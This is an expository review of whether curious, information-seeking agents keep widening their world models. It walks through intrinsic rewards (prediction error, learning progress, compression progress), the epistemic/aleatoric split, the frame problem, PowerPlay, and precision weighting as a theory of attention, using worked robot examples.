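# Curiosity, information-seeking and precision weighting: do they keep widening an agent's world model?

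## What a world model is and how it can widen

A curious agent is a program, robot or animal that chooses some of its actions for what it will learn from them. In machine learning the idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 proposals. Engineers usually build such agents by adding an intrinsic reward, a number the agent computes from its own learning or experience, whether or not it succeeds at any task. Neuroscience has a parallel line of work in active inference, Karl Friston's theory that perception and action both serve to keep an organism's sensations close to its predictions. Its proponents derive information-seeking from that single aim. They also hold that the brain weights each signal by its precision, or estimated reliability (formally, the inverse of its variance).

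Both lines of work give reason to expect that an agent that keeps reducing its ignorance should model more and more of the world, but whether it does depends a good deal on what "more" means.

### A robot and its model

A household robot that clears up mugs is an agent, a system that repeatedly receives observations (camera images, wheel readings) and picks actions (drive, grip, release). Its designers give it a reward, here a number that goes up whenever a mug reaches the dishwasher. Its world model is the part that predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. For example, it predicts that a mug gripped by the handle will lift and that a chair will slide if the robot bumps it.

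*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets this out formally, with homes among its example environments. At time $t$ the home $e$ is in state $s_t$. The robot takes action $a_t$, and the next state follows the distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$. The robot sees only an observation $o_t$ that depends on $s_t$. A world model here is a learned estimate of how states change and how they produce observations.

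The term is now used more loosely. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition and noted that people now apply the label to video generators that don't model actions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model broadly, as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. The older idea is more specific. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions, which it could use to try out alternatives before acting. Modeling its own actions is essential for curiosity, because an agent that seeks information has to predict what it would learn by looking.

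A world model can represent only some worlds, and these make up its hypothesis class. Suppose the robot's model has variables for the position of each chair and mug and for the slipperiness of each patch of floor, but none for people. Its hypothesis class then includes every arrangement of the chairs and mugs, but not a home in which a teenager carries mugs off to a bedroom. The robot's camera still registers that mugs go missing, but its model can at most give each mug some probability of vanishing.

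### Coverage, structure and reach

A world model can widen in three senses, which talk of "learning about the world" tends to run together.

Wider coverage means predicting well in more situations without any new variables or hypotheses. The robot drives over the kitchen tiles when they are dry, wet and greasy, and its predictions of wheel slip improve in all three conditions. Its model already had variables for slipperiness, and only their estimated values have changed. Experiments on curious agents mostly study this kind of widening. For example, Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards within a common framework. By design, each reward could affect the world model only through the experience the agent collected, so none could give the model a new kind of variable.

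A model's structure widens when it gains variables, objects or hypotheses that it could not represent before. If the robot's model gains a variable for who is at home, the missing mugs become partly predictable, even if the robot stays in the same two rooms. A wider structure need not improve predictions straight away. With only a week of data, a model with a new variable for each family member may well predict worse than the crude one it replaced.

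An agent widens its reach by acting to gain access to parts of the world that were out of its range. When the robot pushes the hall door open and rolls through, its model gains no new variables and predicts events in the hall no better than before, so only its reach has widened. New sensors and tools also extend reach. Zhu holds the robot's sensors and actions fixed for simplicity, which is reasonable in an introduction but excludes one of the main ways an agent's world could grow.

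### What one toss of a coin is worth

The quantities that curious agents pursue come from information theory and can be defined using a coin. The coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and the two values are equally likely before the first toss. The robot can toss the coin as many times as its program allows.

The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Averaged over the two possible coins, heads and tails each have probability 0.5 on the first toss, so either outcome has a surprisal of $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit.

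Only some of that bit is about the coin. Say the toss comes up heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this is the 0.8 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Information gain measures the size of the change as the divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.278 \text{ bits}$$

Tails gives the same figure by symmetry, so the expected gain is also 0.278 bits. The other 0.722 bits are noise, which would remain even if the robot already knew that it had the 0.8 coin. Heads would then have a surprisal of 0.322 bits and come up four times in five, while tails would have a surprisal of 2.322 bits and come up once in five. The average, 0.722 bits, is the entropy of the known coin, which is the expected surprisal of an outcome when the predictor has its probabilities exactly right.

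Uncertainty that more data would remove is epistemic, and randomness that no amount of data would remove is aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary settles the second and nothing comparable settles the toss. The robot's coin mixes the two. As heads accumulate, the epistemic part shrinks and the aleatoric part stays where it was:

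| Tosses so far | Expected surprisal of the next toss (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| One head | 0.904 | 0.182 | 0.722 |
| Two heads | 0.787 | 0.065 | 0.722 |

The robot's expected information gains about the coin cannot total more than the one bit it lacked at the start, however long it continues.

Information gain measures how far beliefs move, whether or not they become more certain. If a tail follows the first head, the robot's beliefs return to fifty-fifty, and it is exactly as uncertain as when it began. Yet that tail counts as a gain of 0.322 bits, more than the head before it. A gain in information means a fall in uncertainty only on average, when possible outcomes are weighted by the model's probabilities for them.

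The split holds well beyond coins. Write $h$ for everything the agent has observed and done so far, $o$ for its next observation, and $\theta$ for the unknown facts about its world (here, which coin it has). Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p(o \mid h)]}_{\text{expected surprisal}} = \underbrace{I(o;\theta \mid h)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{H(o \mid h, \theta)}_{\text{aleatoric entropy}}$$

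In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove this for agents that predict by exact Bayesian updating. Rewarding surprisal therefore rewards noise as well as knowledge, and an agent trained this way may keep watching a source of pure randomness, which is called the noisy-TV problem. Rewarding information gain excludes the noise. But as Elmoznino and colleagues point out, it requires someone to specify the space of possible $\theta$, which is hard in a rich environment whose structure nobody knows beforehand, and the Bayesian updating is usually intractable.

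### Noise relative to a model, ignorance relative to a place

What counts as noise depends on the hypothesis class. Suppose a different robot tosses the 0.8 coin, and its model contains a single hypothesis, that all coins are fair. Its expected surprisal is 1 bit per toss, the same as for the earlier robot on its first toss. But its information gain is zero because no toss can change its beliefs, so under its model the whole bit is noise. In fact, 0.278 bits of the expected surprisal per toss are avoidable. After a hundred tosses, the robot with two hypotheses has eliminated nearly all of that excess, while the fair-coin robot has eliminated none. A reward for information gain would give the fair-coin robot no incentive to toss again, although it hasn't discovered the coin's bias. This is a problem for the hope that curiosity alone will widen a model's structure, because the reward is zero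 exactly when a new hypothesis would help.

Larger models show the same effect. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports an experiment with neural networks of different widths on a two-class problem whose true probabilities the experimenters knew. Given 20,000 examples, networks with only one or two hidden units remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data did not help, so the excess would usually be mistaken for randomness in the world, but wider networks removed it. With 200 examples, though, the widest networks almost memorised their data, grew overconfident and moved further from the truth. The robot with a week of data and a variable for every family member faces the same problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example that varies the inputs instead of the network size, in which two classes that overlap on one feature can separate completely once the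 learner has a second. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) concludes more generally that, for many practical sources of uncertainty, the line between aleatoric and epistemic depends on the choice of model class.

Reach also affects whether more data can reduce an agent's uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example that can be adapted to the robot. A light in the locked garage is equally likely to be on or off, and nothing in the rest of the home depends on it. The robot's uncertainty about the light is one bit, and none of it is aleatoric, because anyone who knew the light's state would have no uncertainty left. The robot can collect observations in the kitchen for years without reducing this uncertainty, but one glance into the garage would remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on where the data may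 come from, and so separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. If a small fraction of the observations come from the right place, the uncertainty falls, but the number of observations needed is inversely proportional to that fraction.

Here a reward for information gain looks more promising, since opening the garage has a high expected gain and another lap of the kitchen has none. But the agent can calculate that gain only if its model already represents a garage, a light in it and a door that might open. An agent can enter new territory by accident without any such hypotheses, but to go there in order to learn, it needs a model that allows for the possibility that there is something to learn.

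### The frame problem

An agent that could add anything to its model would still have to decide what is worth adding, which is close to an old puzzle about relevance. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes used the name "frame problem" for a narrow difficulty in logic, that of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. A programmer may have to state, for example, that painting a chair does not move it, and M actions and N properties may require almost M times N such statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical version as more or less solved. Philosophers took up the broader question of how a reasoner decides what is relevant without examining everything it knows. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, imagines a robot that rescues its spare battery by pulling a wagon out of a room, but overlooks the fact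 that a bomb on the wagon will come too. An improved model works out that the walls will keep their colour and has just started to prove how many times the wagon's wheels will turn when the bomb goes off. A third is still listing the implications it should ignore when its bomb explodes. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and argued that no boundary drawn in advance can be safe, because anything might turn out to matter. Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress, because rules about relevance apply only in certain situations, and recognising a situation takes further rules about which of its features are relevant. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, observes that early AI programs avoided the problem by staying in "micro-worlds" whose few relevant features the programmers had fixed beforehand. A fixed hypothesis class protects a curious agent in much the same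 way. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, disagrees with defenders of active inference about whether precision weighting could select what matters instead.

We should therefore expect at least better coverage from an agent that seeks information. It is harder to say whether the agent will keep enlarging the range of things it models once it has little left to learn from testing its existing hypotheses. Its drive to seek information might instead run out, get stuck on noise, or stay within the variables, sensors and rooms that its designers chose.

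## Rewarding surprise, then rewarding learning, 1991–2011

Long before anyone tried to build a curious machine, psychologists were asking what makes people and animals explore. Daniel Berlyne, in *Conflict, Arousal and Curiosity* (1960), named novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity as triggers, and observed that novelty was most rewarding at an intermediate level, between the familiar and the completely new. In Berlyne's account, as summarised by Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, people seek an optimal level of arousal, so they look for information when uncertainty has raised it too far, and for something to explore when it is too low. Building curiosity into a robot requires a numerical measure, but Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) complain in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that psychologists described terms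 such as "novelty" only in words, and often vaguely.

### Rewarding the error or its reduction

In both of Schmidhuber's 1991 proposals, a controller separate from the world model picks the actions and learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), the reward is the model's prediction error. The controller seeks out situations that the model predicts badly, and the model learns from them. As the error falls, so does the reward, and the controller gets "bored" and goes elsewhere.

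Rewarding an agent for its model's errors works if everything in the environment is learnable, but it leads to the noisy-TV problem if some of it is random. Schmidhuber pointed this out in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) and proposed rewarding improvements in the model's reliability instead.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the two rewards in a common notation. Suppose the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arrives in state $s_{t+1}$. If $\theta(s_t, a_t)$ is the prediction of a model $\theta$, its error is the distance

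$$e_t(\theta) = \lVert \theta(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

With $\theta_t$ for the model before it learns from this transition and $\theta_{t+1}$ for the model afterwards, the rewards are

$$r_t^{\text{error}} = e_t(\theta_t) \qquad\qquad r_t^{\text{progress}} = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{t+1})$$

The quantity on the right is learning progress, here measured over a single step.

### Three rooms

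Suppose a robot chooses one of three rooms to visit each hour. Its model predicts the first room with an error of 0, so that room earns nothing under either reward. The second room is learnable, and the error there falls by a tenth with every visit, from 1.0 to 0.9 to 0.81. The third room is pure noise, so the error stays at 1.0. The table shows what the next visit to the second and third rooms would earn, with progress measured as the fall in error from one visit to the next.

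| Visits to the learnable room so far | Error reward, learnable room | Error reward, noise room | Progress reward, learnable room | Progress reward, noise room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.000 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for error has no preference at first between the learnable room and the noise room. After one visit to the learnable room, another visit there would earn only 0.9, so the robot goes to the noise room and stays there, with nine tenths of the learnable room still unlearned.

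A robot rewarded for progress goes to the learnable room and keeps going back. Its rewards there add up to

$$(e_0 - e_1) + (e_1 - e_2) + \dots + (e_{N-1} - e_N) = e_0 - e_N$$

so they can never total more than the error it started with, in this case 1.0. After 50 visits the robot has collected more than 99% of that. If there were a fourth room with something left to learn, the robot would now prefer it. With only these three, every choice earns next to nothing, and the robot has no reason to do one thing rather than another. It is bored because it has used up the supply of reducible error, and no amount of cleverness in the controller can create more.

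Schmidhuber tested the progress reward in a simulated world of 100 states that reacted to the agent partly at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. The curious agent found the states where its model could still improve and concentrated on them.

How one measures progress matters more than the table suggests. The one-step formula tests the updated model on the transition it has just learned from. Suppose the noise is a fair coin that shows +1 or −1, and the model first predicts 0, then moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. After a +1 it predicts 0.1, so its error on that toss falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and the agent records progress of 0.1. On average the agent earns 0.1 per toss for ever, while its reward from the learnable room keeps shrinking. So with a fixed learning rate, the one-step formula need not suppress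 the reward for noise as training proceeds, although Bhaskara and Wang expect it to. Schmidhuber's own designs average over many experiences. In one of them, a second network learns to predict how the model's output is about to change, and the size of that predicted change is the reward. For the coin, the upward and downward changes cancel, and the reward goes to about zero.

Neither reward penalizes forgetting, because, as Bhaskara and Wang stress, both depend only on the current transition. If learning about one room worsens the model's predictions in another, the agent loses no reward, and it can later earn more by relearning the other room. The limit of 1.0 per room therefore holds only if the model doesn't forget.

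### Learning the odds of a random event

The odds of a random event can be worth learning, as with the coin of unknown bias, though the three-room example treats noise as worthless. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, built an agent that is rewarded for learning such odds. For each action in each state, it estimates the probability of each next state as the fraction of trials in which that state followed. Its reward is the amount by which a new trial changes those estimates. Storck and colleagues tried three measures of change, one modelled on the divergence that defines information gain.

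Storck and colleagues tested their agent in a world of 100 states. In 99 of them every action had a fixed result, and in the last every action led to a random state. An agent rewarded for prediction error would be drawn to that last state and stay. Their agent also learned to go there as fast as it could, but for a better reason, since almost all the probabilities that took many trials to estimate were in that state. The true entropies of the world's transitions summed to 460.5. Random exploration needed 1.6 billion steps to bring the model's estimate of that sum to 459.0, and the curious agent needed 26 million.

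After many trials, the reward shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of trials. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite sum, so the agent loses interest more and more slowly and never loses it entirely. By convention, the first trial of an action earns nothing, and if the result is always the same, the estimate never changes afterwards. The agent therefore earns no reward for discovering, for example, that a door always leads to the hall.

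### A robot on a play mat

Storck's agent kept a separate count for every state. A physical robot cannot do this because it never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to decide which situations are similar enough to compare. If it only compared its latest error with the previous one, it could mistake a change of activity for learning. When it walked from the noise room into the mastered room, its error would fall from 1.0 to 0, and it would count that as ten times its largest improvement in the learnable room. Oudeyer and colleagues describe robots that, for this reason, would seek sudden switches between activities instead of getting better at any of them.

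Their solution, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, groups experiences into regions. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers that records its sensor readings, its action and what it sensed next. At first all of them belong to one region. When a region holds too many (about 250), the program cuts it in two along one of the recorded sensor or action values, at the point that leaves the outcomes within each half as uniform as possible. Every region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. If $\bar{e}_R(n)$ is the average of roughly the last 25 errors in region $R$ after $n$ predictions there, the region's learning progress is

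$$LP_R = \bar{e}_R(n - 15) - \bar{e}_R(n)$$

The robot considers a number of possible actions, works out which region each belongs to, and usually takes the one whose region shows the most progress. Otherwise, it picks an action at random.

A simulated wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to sounds. Some pitches made the toy move at random, and others made it jump to the robot. At the remaining pitches it stood still, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. After trying everything for about 250 steps, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump, which is easy to predict. It then moved on to the pitches that kept the toy still. Throughout, it largely avoided the pitches that made the toy move at random. Over 100 runs, it learned the stationary case about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

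Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash, and it had three yes-or-no sensors, for an object in view, something in its mouth, and something swinging in front of it. In the run they describe in detail, it began with random actions and then did the following, in this order:

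1. looked around without biting or bashing
2. bit in all directions, mostly at nothing
3. bashed in all directions
4. looked back and forth around one of the toys
5. bit the toy that could be bitten, in two separate periods
6. bashed the toy that could be bashed.

Nobody had programmed this order, and it varied between runs. In 200 runs of a simulation fitted to data from the real robot, looking came first and misdirected attempts preceded successful ones for both skills in only 34%. The simulated robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78%.

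The result is impressive for such a simple rule, but it also shows the rule's limits. The robot formed new regions only by splitting along sensor or motor values that its designers had given it, so its coverage grew without adding new variables. It could not walk, so it was confined to one play mat. Its designers had also supplied the biting and bashing movements, and sensors that registered exactly what those movements did.

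### Progress as compression

A reward that could pay for new variables has to measure more than the error of a given set of predictors. When error means surprisal, learning progress is a number of bits, and Elmoznino and colleagues, who study whether pretrained sequence models could compute it, write it in this form. Schmidhuber had extended the idea to an agent's entire past in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), and gave it a fuller mathematical treatment in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*. Let $h$ be the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits needed to write down the model $p$ plus all the corrections to its predictions of $h$. When learning turns $p_{\text{old}}$ into $p_{\text{new}}$, the intrinsic reward is

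$$r^{\text{int}} = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Both models are evaluated on the same history, so switching rooms cannot be mistaken for progress. The model's length also counts, so an agent gains nothing by memorising everything.

Suppose the household robot whose mugs go missing has logged 1,000 evenings, and a mug vanished on 200 of them, always when the teenager's shoes stood by the door. A model that gives each evening a 20% chance of a missing mug needs 0.722 bits per evening to record what happened, or 722 bits in all. If a variable for the teenager takes 100 bits to describe and predicts the losses perfectly, adding it saves a net 622 bits. After one week, it would have saved only about 5 bits, less than the 100 needed to describe it.

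So compression progress can reward wider structure, which a reward for information gain within a fixed hypothesis class cannot. But the learner earns this reward only after its learning algorithm has come up with the new variable. In Schmidhuber's theory the model can be any computer program, but the ideal way of choosing among programs is not computable, and practical learners search a much smaller set. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which a very short program can generate. A learner that only counts which digits tend to follow which will predict them no better than by guessing, earn no reward and stop studying them.

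Testing every revised model on the entire history also takes more computation as that history grows. The systems that Schmidhuber and colleagues had built by then used only parts of it.

### PowerPlay

The agents so far choose among experiences that the environment offers. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that invents its own next task. It keeps a problem solver, which may be any program or neural network, and a list of the tasks it has learned so far. A search procedure proposes pairs, each consisting of a new task and a modified solver, and accepts a pair only if it can show that

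- the old solver cannot do the new task
- the modified solver can
- the modified solver can still do every task on the list.

Then the cycle starts again. The search first tries pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so it tends to find the simplest task that is not yet solvable. Doing an old task faster or with less memory also counts as a new task. The last condition rules out the forgetting that is a problem with the 1991 rewards, although checking it may take up most of the running time.

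PowerPlay improves a solver, not necessarily a world model, though a task can be to predict something. Of the designs here, it comes closest to a drive that does not run out. Schmidhuber compares it to Gödel's method of strengthening a formal theory by adding statements it could not prove. With fixed storage, it must eventually stop. Each version of the solver can do some task that any given earlier version could not, so no version recurs, and a solver of $b$ bits has only $2^b$ versions. The practical limit comes much sooner. Schmidhuber expects the system to find it harder and harder to invent new tasks without losing old skills, and compares this with people after infancy. More storage would postpone the end but would not make the tasks worth doing. Schmidhuber suggests that people occasionally insert their own tasks to push the system in a useful direction.

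### What lies beyond the next lesson

Rewarding learning progress moves an agent on from what it has mastered, but only to things it can reach, represent and learn. Oudeyer and colleagues call these "progress niches", and note that they depend on the agent's body and history as much as on its surroundings. Suppose the three-room robot has a fourth room behind a closed door. It has no record of progress there, so it will go in only if it pushes the door at random or recognises a resemblance to something it knows. Resemblance can help to a degree, as in Schmidhuber's example where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. An agent that has opened a few of each can learn to open the next red one.

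Resemblance doesn't help when learning progress comes late. If the error in a room would stay flat for the first hundred visits and then drop sharply, an agent that estimates progress from its last forty predictions will leave long before the drop. A room that displays the digits of π is worse for an agent that can only count digits, because its error there never falls. The agent leaves that room just as it leaves the noise, because its reward doesn't distinguish the two.

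## Precision weighting as a theory of attention, 2010–2017

A robot that seeks learning progress avoids noise by going somewhere else, but animals often can't, because fog, dusk and background chatter are part of their habitats. According to Friston and other neuroscientists, the brain copes by giving unreliable signals less weight, and attention is the process of assigning these weights.

### Weighing an error

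The idea is part of predictive coding, a theory of how the brain perceives. It arranges brain areas in a hierarchy, with details such as edges near the bottom and patterns that span more space or time higher up. Each pair of neighbouring levels repeats the same cycle:

1. The higher level sends down a prediction of what the lower level is about to register.
2. The lower level subtracts the prediction from what it does register, which leaves a prediction error.
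3. It multiplies the error by the error's precision.
4. It passes the weighted error up, and the higher level revises its estimate and so its next prediction.

Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, assign prediction errors to pyramidal cells near the surface of the cortex. They equate precision with the gain of those cells, or how strongly the cells respond to a given input. Van de Cruys, Evers and colleagues (2014), in *Precise Minds in Uncertain Worlds*, consider the importance of prediction errors in the brain well established but describe this architecture as still under investigation.

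For a single unknown quantity with Gaussian uncertainty, the revision is exact Bayesian updating, as Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues (2014) explain in *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*. If the belief has mean $\mu$ and precision $\pi_x$, and an observation $u$ has precision $\pi_u$, then

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \pi_x + \pi_u \qquad\qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{\pi_u}{\pi_{\text{new}}}\,(u - \mu)$$

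Suppose the household robot estimates that a mug stands 10 cm from the edge of a table, with a precision of 1 (a standard deviation of 1 cm). Its camera reads 14 cm, an error of 4 cm. In good light the camera has a precision of 4, so the error gets a weight of 4/5 and the estimate moves to 13.2 cm. At dusk the camera's precision is 0.25, so the same error gets a weight of 0.25/1.25, or 1/5, and the estimate moves to 10.8 cm. The reading in good light also carries more information, 1.16 bits compared with 0.16 at dusk.

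Wrong weights can increase the robot's error. The table shows its average squared error after one reading, if its initial belief was sound. Without a reading, the average would be 1.00.

| Camera's true precision | Precision the robot assumes | Weight on the error | Average squared error after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
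| 0.25 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.60 |

A robot wastes good readings if it gives its camera too little weight, and giving a bad camera too much weight leaves it worse off than not using the camera at all.

### How an agent estimates precision

A signal does not indicate its own reliability, so an agent has to estimate precision as well, which includes estimating how fast the world changes. Suppose the robot assumes that nobody ever moves the mug. Each reading in good light adds 4 to the precision of its belief, so the weight on new errors falls from 4/5 for the first reading to 4/9 for the second and 4/101 for the twenty-fifth. By then the robot has almost stopped learning, and it will take a long time to notice if someone does move the mug.

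The Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, the model that Mathys and colleagues describe, avoids this by letting beliefs go stale. Before each new reading, it adds the change it expects, $v$, to the variance $\sigma$ left over from last time, so the precision of its prediction is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{\sigma + v}$$

After the first reading, the robot's variance is 0.2. If it expects the mug to drift between readings with a variance of 1, its variance rises to 1.2 before the second reading, which then gets a weight of 0.83 instead of 0.44. Every later reading also gets a weight of about 0.83. So expected volatility raises the learning rate, and an agent that expects change keeps learning indefinitely, but this robot learns only the latest position of the same mug.

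The filter estimates volatility from errors too. It compares how far the belief moved, plus the variance that remains, with the variance it had predicted:

$$\delta = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}} + (\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu)^2}{\sigma + v} - 1$$

For the reading of 14 cm in good light, this is (0.2 + 3.2²)/1 − 1 = 9.44, so the filter raises its estimate of volatility. A reading of 10.5 cm would have given −0.64 and lowered it. A further level can track how much the volatility varies, and the modeller can add as many levels as they like, but the top level always depends on a constant that the filter does not estimate.

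However, the robot can't tell from a large error alone what caused it. It should learn faster if someone has moved the mug, but more slowly if the camera is failing. For this reason, *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* treats volatility and sensory noise as separate sources of uncertainty. Van de Cruys and colleagues stress that the brain has no direct way to tell noise from real change, so its estimates of precision will sometimes be wrong.

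### Attention in the Posner task

In *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, Feldman and Friston (2010) proposed that attention is the process of inferring precision. On their account, attending to a place means expecting precise signals from it, and this expectation increases the gain on prediction errors that arise there.

They tested the idea in simulation on a task devised by the psychologist Michael Posner. A person stares at the centre of a screen, where an arrow points left or right, and then presses a button when a target appears. The arrow usually points to the side where the target then appears, and people respond faster when it does, even though they never move their eyes.

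In the simulation, the cue raises the expected precision of signals from one side. A target there produces high-gain errors that quickly revise the model's beliefs, while a target on the other side produces low-gain errors, so evidence accumulates slowly and the response comes late. According to Brown and Friston, the simulation also reproduced two features of the brain's electrical response to a target on the uncued side. The early waves are slightly weaker than usual, which fits low gain, and a later wave called the P3b is stronger, which fits a belated revision of where to attend. When Feldman and Friston presented attended and unattended stimuli together, the two competed for representation, although the model had no separate mechanism for competition.

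A simulation shows only that the account could be right. Brown and Friston looked for the gain changes by recording magnetic fields from the brains of 14 people doing the task. Participants took about 333 milliseconds to respond to correctly cued targets on the left and 355 to miscued ones, and the difference was nearly the same on the right. Brown and Friston fitted a model of the visual system to the recordings and compared eight versions of it, which differed in where the cue could change the gain. The comparison made it almost certain that gain differences in the cells that signal prediction errors contributed to the responses. But all eight versions shared a predictive-coding design, so the result supports gain changes within that design but doesn't count against other theories of attention.

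In *Spatial Attention, Precision, and Bayesian Inference*, Vossel, Mathys and colleagues (2014) compared competing explanations more directly. Fifteen people made eye movements to targets over 612 trials, while the share of correct cues switched without warning between 88%, 69% and 50%. They used a hierarchical filter to estimate each person's changing beliefs, then tested which quantity best explained how fast the eyes moved. The precision of the belief explained this better than the alternatives, including the estimated probability of the target's location and the surprise it caused. This is good evidence that people track reliability and act on it, at least when reliability is what varies.

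### Rich models and frugal ones

Precision might also control how much of its model an agent uses. The philosopher Andy Clark developed this idea in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) and summarised it in a blog post, *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*. He suggests that the brain continually estimates which strategy would leave it least uncertain in the present task, and uses precision to switch between rich models and simple cues. For example, a gannet diving for fish folds its wings just before it hits the water, and it can time this from how fast the image in its eye expands, without working out its height or speed. In the extreme case, where the raw sensory data alone determine the right response, precision weighting could shut out the higher levels of the model altogether.

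In Clark's account, a good model guides action well and has few parameters. That is a sensible rule for an animal with limited energy, but it discourages widening the model. A gannet that dives successfully using one cue has no reason to add wind to its model until its dives begin to fail.

### Two films at once

Posner's arrows fit the theory because people can learn that signals from the place an arrow points to tend to be precise. In *Attention in the predictive mind*, Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017) accept this but argue that the theory fails when people simply decide what to attend to. Their example is a 1975 experiment in which Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen used half-silvered mirrors to superimpose films of a hand game and a ball game. Viewers could follow either game and switch at will.

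The size of the prediction errors cannot explain what the viewers did. Someone who follows the hand game predicts it fairly well, so most of the error comes from the ball game. If attention went to the largest error, the ball game would capture it. If it went to the smallest, unexpected bangs and flashes would repel it. Defenders of the theory therefore explain the viewers' attention by precision instead. But the two films were equally clear, and the viewers had no reason to expect otherwise. When a viewer switches to the ball game, the only thing that has changed is what the viewer has decided to watch. Ransom and colleagues conclude that something other than Bayesian minimisation of prediction error must set the precision weights.

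The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, whose version of the theory Ransom and colleagues criticise, treats attending as a kind of action, like turning on a torch. By raising the gain on one signal, a person samples the world differently. Ransom and colleagues reply that this does not address the source of the problem, since the viewer could just as well have raised the gain on the other film. In *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, Clark (2017) answers that voluntary attention comes from changing sets of beliefs, whereas the objection traces it to unanalysed desires. On this view, a viewer who decides to follow the ball game has acquired new beliefs, and these change the precision.

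Clark's answer keeps the theory unified but changes what precision means. If a decision can raise the weight on a film that is no clearer than its rival, precision reflects what the viewer is trying to do as well as how reliable the signal is. The theory then needs an account of where the relevant beliefs come from. *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* shows how such a belief could work, by making the precision of each signal depend on the context. The simulated agent explores by giving less weight to signals that are irrelevant in the current context, but the modellers specified in advance how precision depends on context. Whether an agent could learn for itself, through precision weighting, which signals are relevant is a harder question, closer to the frame problem.

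Another response is to give up the claim that precision explains all of attention. *A World Unto Itself* uses "attention" for both precision weighting and the choice of where to look for information, but treats them as distinct. In *The Many Faces of Attention*, Ransom and Fazelpour (2020) argue that precision weighting is too narrow to count as attention, because it may not cover attention influenced by emotion, attention to a feature such as colour, or attention to one's own thoughts.

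### When every error counts

Van de Cruys and colleagues proposed in 2014 that precision in autism is too high and doesn't adapt. On their account, autistic people compute prediction errors normally but give them a uniformly high weight, so accidental details count as much as real regularities. Every small deviation then requires new learning. The resulting predictions fit past events closely but rarely apply to new ones, much as an oversized neural network memorises its training data. More abstract representations fail to form, because forming them requires ignoring some differences between cases.

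This would also affect exploration. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite Oudeyer's robots, which chose activities by estimating where their predictions would improve. A child for whom every error is equally important has no such guide, and may linger over details or prefer surroundings that are already predictable. Giving too much weight to new information could thus narrow the range of things a person explores.

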